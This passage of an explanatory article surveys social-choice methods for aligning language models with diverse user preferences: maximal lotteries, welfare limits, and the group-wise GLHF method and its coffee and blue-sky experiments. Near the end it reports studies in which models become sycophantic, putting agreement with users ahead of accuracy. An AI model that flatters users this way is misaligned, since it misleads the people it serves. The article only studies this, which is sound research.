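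Maximal lotteries also violate monotonicity, the axiom that an answer shouldn't lose probability when some people come to like it more. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 20% rank them B, C, A, another 20% C, A, B and the last 20% C, B, A. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60% to 40%, so the lottery picks each answer a third of the time. Now the last group decides that A is better than B. A's win rate against B rises to 80% and nothing else changes, but A's probability falls to 20%. C's probability rises to 60%, because B, the only answer that beats C, now loses to A by more.

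Kim and colleagues add two axioms. The first requires a policy to give each answer a probability of at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who rank it first. The second limits how much probability a group can gain for its favourite by misreporting its other preferences. The Borda rule and maximal lotteries violate both. A random dictatorship, which picks a random person and gives their favourite answer, satisfies both axioms and monotonicity.

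However, a developer can't compute a random dictatorship from win rates alone. If half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every comparison splits evenly. The win rates are the same if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, but nobody ranks A first in this case, while half the population did in the other. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-choice shares are consistent with the win rates and choose a policy close to them. They prove that their method satisfies all four axioms, though with weaker proportionality than a random dictatorship.

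Their analysis assumes that people choose without noise. With noise, if the meat eaters care less, the meat recipe wins 37% of comparisons even though 51% of users prefer it, so reading win rates as shares of the population would undercount the majority. The noise that helps a method find a high average also makes it harder to estimate how many users prefer each option.

### Limiting harm instead of equalising

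Gölz and colleagues measure the total loss, while Wojtowicz and colleagues study who bears it. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's gain or loss relative to choosing between two options at random, then maximise total welfare while limiting how much anyone can lose. In the lasagne example, if everyone's preferences are equally strong, always giving the meat recipe means that meat eaters gain 0.5 and vegetarians lose 0.5. If nobody may lose more than 0.1, the best policy gives the meat recipe 60% of the time. Tightening the limit as far as possible gives the policy that is best for the worst-off person, so a developer can adjust the limit to choose any balance between total welfare and the welfare of the worst-off.

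This requires estimates of individual or group preferences, which pooled comparisons don't supply. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that utilities are linear in known features of the answers.

### The case for averaging

Defenders of averaging can reply that users make many requests, so their wins and losses may even out. Suppose a user makes 100 requests that each split the population 51 to 49, and has a 51% chance of being in the majority each time. A model that always follows the majority satisfies them 51 times on average, compared with 50 if it tosses a coin, and few users fall far below the average. But if the same people are in the minority every time, for example because of their religion or dialect, the model never satisfies them. The distortion results treat each prompt separately, so a developer would have to follow the same people across many prompts to learn which case applies.

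A second reply appeals to impartiality. If you didn't know which group you would belong to, always giving the meat recipe would give you the best chance of a useful answer. The objection is that an average gives no credit for a fair chance. If the population split exactly 50–50, always giving the meat recipe would have the same average as tossing a coin to choose the recipe, although only the coin gives everyone a chance of a useful answer. Preferring the coin means rejecting the axioms that Harsanyi's theorem applies to society's preferences, because they require a society that is indifferent between the two recipes to be indifferent between either recipe and any lottery over the two.

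Averaging also accounts for how many users want each answer. Suppose 99% of users want the meat recipe and 1% want the vegetarian one, and each values their own choice at 1 and the other at 0. The policy that is best for the worst-off group would still give each recipe half the time. Compared with always giving the meat recipe, this halves the expected utility of 99 users in every 100 to raise that of the remaining one from 0 to 0.5. Proportional fairness avoids this by giving the vegetarian recipe 1% of the time.

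One comparison per person is enough for NLHF to keep average welfare within a constant factor of the best possible. The example with ten answers shows that no such guarantee holds for the worst-off user, so a developer who wants to protect that user has to collect more comparisons from each person.

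## Can answers fitted to groups of users reduce the loss?

RLHF, DPO and NLHF usually train one policy that answers every user alike. Suppose half of users value answer a at 1 and answer b at 0, and the other half value a at 0 and b at 1. A policy that gives a with probability p has an average utility of 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every p. Even a developer who knew everyone's utilities couldn't do better with one policy. But a model that receives the user's group as input can give each group the answer it prefers, which raises the average to 1.

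The same limit applied to the lasagne recipes, which had a 51–49 split. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses such a split to argue for reward models that developers can fit to each user.

Brodkey and colleagues designed Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) to overcome this limit with one comparison per user. The developer lists the groups before training. The system needs each user's group memberships both when it collects comparisons and when it answers. Every policy it gives a user must satisfy the KL constraint.

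They define distortion separately for each group, as the best that one fixed policy could give its members divided by what they actually get. This ratio can therefore be below 1. In the example with two halves, it is 0.5 for the whole population, because the model does twice as well as the best single policy.

### Users who belong to several groups

If no user belongs to two groups, a developer can run NLHF on each group. Overlaps make this harder. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a lasagne recipe, of whom 600 are parents, 100 are vegetarians and 60 are both. Everyone values the recipe they want, meat or vegetarian, at 1 and the other at 0. Separate training gives parents a meat recipe and vegetarians a vegetarian one, but the 60 vegetarian parents can get only one of the two policies.

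If the system treats them as parents, the vegetarians average 0.4 when they could have had 1. Treating them as vegetarians gives everyone the right recipe. But a rule that always puts vegetarians first would fail on other prompts, such as a question about family holidays, where being a parent probably matters more.

The developer could instead train a policy for each combination of group memberships. With 20 groups, there are up to 2^20 combinations, or about a million, and most would contain too few users to learn from.

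### How GLHF learns from a comparison

GLHF keeps a policy and a weight for each group. When a user arrives, it mixes the policies of that user's groups in proportion to their weights (adjusted for each group's learning rate). It then shows the user two answers and updates the weights and policies of those groups.

Suppose a user is a vegetarian parent. The vegetarians' policy gives the vegetarian recipe 60% of the time, and the parents' policy gives it 10% of the time. If these policies' shares of the mixture are 0.2 and 0.8, this user gets the vegetarian recipe 20% of the time. The user sees both recipes and picks the vegetarian one. With two answers, the winner's score is the probability that the mixture gave the loser, here 0.8, and the loser's score is minus the winner's probability, here −0.2, so a win counts for more when the mixture gave the winner a low probability.

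Averaging these scores over each policy's answers gives the vegetarians' policy 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4 and the parents' policy −0.1. The mixture always scores zero. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first update multiplies the vegetarians' weight by 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 and the parents' weight by 0.95. Their shares become 0.24 and 0.76.

The second update moves both policies towards the winning answer by multiplying each answer's probability by e^(0.5 × score) and rescaling. If a policy exceeds the KL limit, GLHF moves it back to the nearest policy within the limit. The vegetarians' policy now gives the vegetarian recipe 71% of the time, and the parents' policy gives it 15% of the time. The next vegetarian parent will get the vegetarian recipe 29% of the time instead of 20%.

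The proof relies on the mixture's score of zero, which means that the first update only moves weight between groups and never changes the total. Later adjustments to the learning rates can raise the total, but only slightly. If a group's policy kept beating the mixture among the group's own members, the group's weight would grow without limit, which is impossible. The second update ensures that no fixed policy can keep beating the group's policy by much. Together, the two updates ensure that no permitted fixed policy has a large average advantage over GLHF within any group.

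This guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all rounds of training. To answer a user, the system can pick a past round at random and use that round's mixture. This is practical with a short list of answers, but with a language model, the system would have to store a copy of the model from every round. Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD to avoid this same memory problem.

### What the guarantee gives each group

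With enough comparisons, every group's average utility is within the factor L/ℓ_β (2.34 when β is log 99) of what its own best fixed policy would give. The guarantee holds for all groups at once, even if they overlap.

For K groups and m answers, the largest margin by which a fixed policy can beat GLHF within group k is of order

√((m − 1)(1 + τ + log(K/δ)) / (T · p_k)),

where T is the number of comparisons, p_k is the group's share of users and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The product T · p_k is the expected number of comparisons from the group. The number of groups matters much less, because it enters only through a logarithm.

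For example, suppose there are a million comparisons over ten answers, with τ at 0.5, β at log 99 and six groups. At 95% confidence, the full formula lowers the guaranteed average utility by 0.11 for a group that makes up 10% of users. With 6,000 groups, the reduction for a group of that size is 0.17. Group size matters more. With six groups, the reduction is 0.36 for a group that makes up 1% of users. That leaves a guarantee of at most about 0.07, because the guarantee before the reduction is only 0.43 even if the group's best policy is worth 1.

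If users are grouped by something unrelated to their tastes, such as birth month, no method can guarantee better than L/ℓ_β, the same limit as for a single policy. To do better, a developer needs groups whose members share some tastes.

The developer should also include the whole population as one of the groups. Suppose three equally common kinds of user all value answer a at 1 and answer b at 0. One group contains the first two kinds and another contains the last two. If only the second kind gets a, each group gets half of its maximum average utility, but the population gets only a third. The group averages overstate the population's average because the second kind counts in both groups.

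### Groups that agree

A stronger guarantee holds when a group's members like the same answer. A user's shortfall is the utility of their favourite answer minus the utility of what they get. Brodkey and colleagues apply the linearisation lemma to shortfalls instead of utilities and find that, apart from error due to limited data, a group's average shortfall under GLHF is at most L/ℓ_β times its average shortfall under the best fixed policy. If one permitted policy gives every member their favourite, both shortfalls are zero and the group's distortion is 1.

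Grouping users can help even when the members of a group only approximately agree. If 95% of a group value the vegetarian recipe at 1 and the other 5% value only the meat one, the best fixed policy has a shortfall of 0.05. With β at log 99, GLHF's shortfall is at most 0.117, so the ratio is at most 1.08. But with a 70–30 split, this bound is 2.36, no better than the general one. A tight KL limit also weakens the bound, because it can stop a policy from giving even a unanimous favourite often enough.

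The same argument works for NLHF if the whole population agrees. Dividing users into groups helps because people within a well-chosen group are more likely to agree.

### The coffee and blue-sky experiments

The first of two experiments is the coffee study described earlier. It uses ratings from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people scored four coffees from 1 to 5. Brodkey and colleagues rescaled the ratings to utilities between 0 and 1 and set aside 375 people to help choose the groups, which left 3,369. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people who rated their coffee expertise at 4 or below, parents, and people who mainly work from home.

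The starting policy served all four coffees equally often, and the KL limit of 0.5 allowed a policy to serve one coffee up to about 73% of the time.

In the second experiment, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas, which differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. Four answers were correct and two were wrong. The researchers made artificial people by randomly combining each persona's ratings into sets of six, and used 1,497 of these people for training and testing.

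This table gives the distortion for whichever group did worst in each run, averaged over runs:

| Experiment | GLHF | NLHF | GLHF with everyone as the only group | Untrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, no noise | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Coffee, β = 4 | 1.09 | 1.27 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Blue sky, no noise | 1.07 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.74 |
| Blue sky, β = 4 | 1.06 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.74 |

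NLHF served the worst-off group of coffee drinkers less well than the untrained policy did. It moved towards the coffees the population as a whole liked, which older people, women and people with less expertise tended not to prefer. Loosening the KL limit on training made NLHF better for the population but worse for these three groups. On the sky question, the untrained policy did badly because it answered wrongly a third of the time.

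GLHF hardly raised average utility for coffee drinkers as a whole. The population's distortion was 0.992, compared with 1.005 for NLHF, a difference of about 1%. Groups with unusual tastes benefited most.

The choice of groups helps explain why that benefit was so large. The researchers picked three coffee groups whose preferences ran against the population's and two whose preferences matched it, and they had already explored the data before setting people aside. For the sky question, they picked the four least typical of eight candidate groups and one more typical one. The results therefore show what GLHF can do for groups that a developer already suspects of disagreeing with the population, but not how much an arbitrary group would gain.

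The sky experiment also suits the method unusually well, because all systematic differences between the artificial people come from the four persona attributes, and the groups cover three of these. Real people differ in many ways that no list of groups would include.

Neither experiment included RLHF, DPO, or a second method that uses group membership, so we can't tell whether a reward model given each user's groups would have done as well. Training a separate model for each combination of groups would have been an easy comparison in the sky experiment, which had only eight combinations, each with about 170 people in the training data.

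The experiments don't test the theorem's numerical guarantee either. For the smallest coffee group, the 95% error bound on the margin is about 2.5, but no margin can exceed 1. GLHF did far better than the theorem guarantees, but the experiments used lists of four and six options and didn't require training a language model.

### Does fitting answers to individuals help more?

A group with only one user would supply a single comparison, too little for GLHF to give that user a useful guarantee. Other methods learn about individuals by assuming that people's tastes share a common structure. *LoRe* (2025), for instance, learns a set of basic rewards from many people, then estimates how much weight a new user puts on each. The estimate needs only a few comparisons, but it works only if a weighted sum of those rewards describes the user's tastes well.

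Training a separate model for each user would be expensive. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) instead build a small portfolio of models, with a nearly optimal one for every weighting of a given set of rewards. Their bound on the portfolio's size grows quickly with the number of rewards. At one fairly fine setting (μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01 in their notation), the bound is 557 models for two rewards and about 232,000 for three. They try to keep the portfolio smaller than this by training a model only where the existing ones aren't good enough, and then discarding redundant models.

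Tests on real people suggest that the average gain from individual training is small. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which, and rated them from 0 to 100. Compared with the generic model, DPO on everyone's pooled preferences scored 4.3 points higher, and a version of DPO that also learned each person's preferences scored 5.8 points higher. A model given a description of the user in its prompt scored 3.6 points lower than the generic model, largely because its replies were shorter.

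*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the original ratings from 1,396 people. A simple pooled model predicted which of two answers a person would rate higher 65.8% of the time. Adding information about the person improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model improved it by 1.11 points. People differed consistently in what they rewarded, especially in how much they liked long answers, but about six conversations per person were too few to measure those differences.

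That finding is also a reason for caution about *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), which ranked language models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users. With Bradley–Terry scores, the individual rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. Real differences in taste could cause this, but so could noise in rankings based on one person's votes. With Elo scores, the correlation for the same users was 0.43.

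These results are averages over all participants, so the benefits for particular groups could still be larger. The coffee experiment shows that a method can raise the overall average by about 1% while helping some groups much more.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether a language model could stand in for their participants. Even when given a participant's own conversations, GPT-4o identified that person's favourite version only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Simulated users recovered the broad ranking of the versions, but GPT-4o's low accuracy on individuals is a reason to give the coffee ratings more weight than the blue-sky ones.

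### Who decides what counts as a group?

In GLHF, the developer lists the groups, and a group that isn't listed has no guarantee of its own. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) treats each country in an opinion survey as one group. Answers that suit French people well on average could still serve French vegetarians badly. In GLHF, a developer can list France, vegetarians and French vegetarians as groups, provided the last is large enough to learn from.

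Users can be grouped by what they ask for as well as by demographics. Chen and colleagues found that adding demographics and experience with AI lowered prediction accuracy by 0.55 percentage points. People's requests for shorter or longer answers were more informative, and even requests in earlier conversations reflected how much they rewarded length. Grouping users by whether they have asked for short answers may therefore be more useful than grouping them by whether they are over 45.

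A user's preferences can also change with the topic. *EXACT* (2026) describes a user whose preferences about summaries shifted between topics. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) assumes that preference groups stay fixed over time, and lists this as a limitation. A developer using GLHF could define groups by conversation as well as by person, but would have to choose the groups before training.

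The system also needs a reliable way to tell who belongs to a group. *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors* (2025) found that most of the models it tested could infer attributes such as age and education, and adapted their answers even when they had only the dialogue. But different signs of the same identity can lead to different answers. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that, of the cues it compared, dialect had the least typical effect on models' behaviour. Someone whose dialect suggests one group and whose profile names another could get a policy meant for other people.

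People may not want the system to guess. In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants rated the acceptability of methods that ask for their preferences at 74 out of 100, and of methods that infer them from things like chat history or psychological traits at 53. People can refuse to share an attribute, but they then lose the protection of any group defined by it. In the coffee experiment, for example, people who didn't report their age couldn't belong to the group aged 45 or over.

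### When should everyone get the same answer?

One of the wrong answers in the blue-sky experiment was that the sky reflects the oceans. If a group of users preferred that answer, GLHF would learn to give it to them, because its only information about truth is what people choose. The measured distortion could be close to 1 even though the group was getting a false answer.

*OP-Bench* (2026) tests for over-personalisation, including cases where a model puts agreeing with the user ahead of accuracy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), adding a profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. However, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found no increase for GPT 5.1.

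Training one model for everyone doesn't avoid sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues found that their two fine-tuned models, including one trained only on pooled preferences, were more sycophantic than the others. Participants also rated more sycophantic conversations higher, so comparisons reward sycophancy whether or not the developer fits answers to groups.

For factual questions, a developer can remove the wrong answers before training, so that the model varies only how it explains the right answer to each group. In the sky experiment, this would leave four correct explanations, ranging from two sentences about scattered colours to a discussion of wavelengths. GLHF, like NLHF, keeps its guarantee relative to the best remaining policy.

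Political questions are harder because there may be no agreed list of wrong answers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* recommends that models recognise a user's views but also introduce other perspectives when appropriate. If users prefer replies that agree with them, training on their comparisons will discourage models from introducing those perspectives. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that models could form echo chambers around individual users, and a separate policy for each political group could form one around the whole group. A developer who wants people to encounter opposing arguments would have to require them in every group's answers, even if that lowers the average utility inferred from users' choices.
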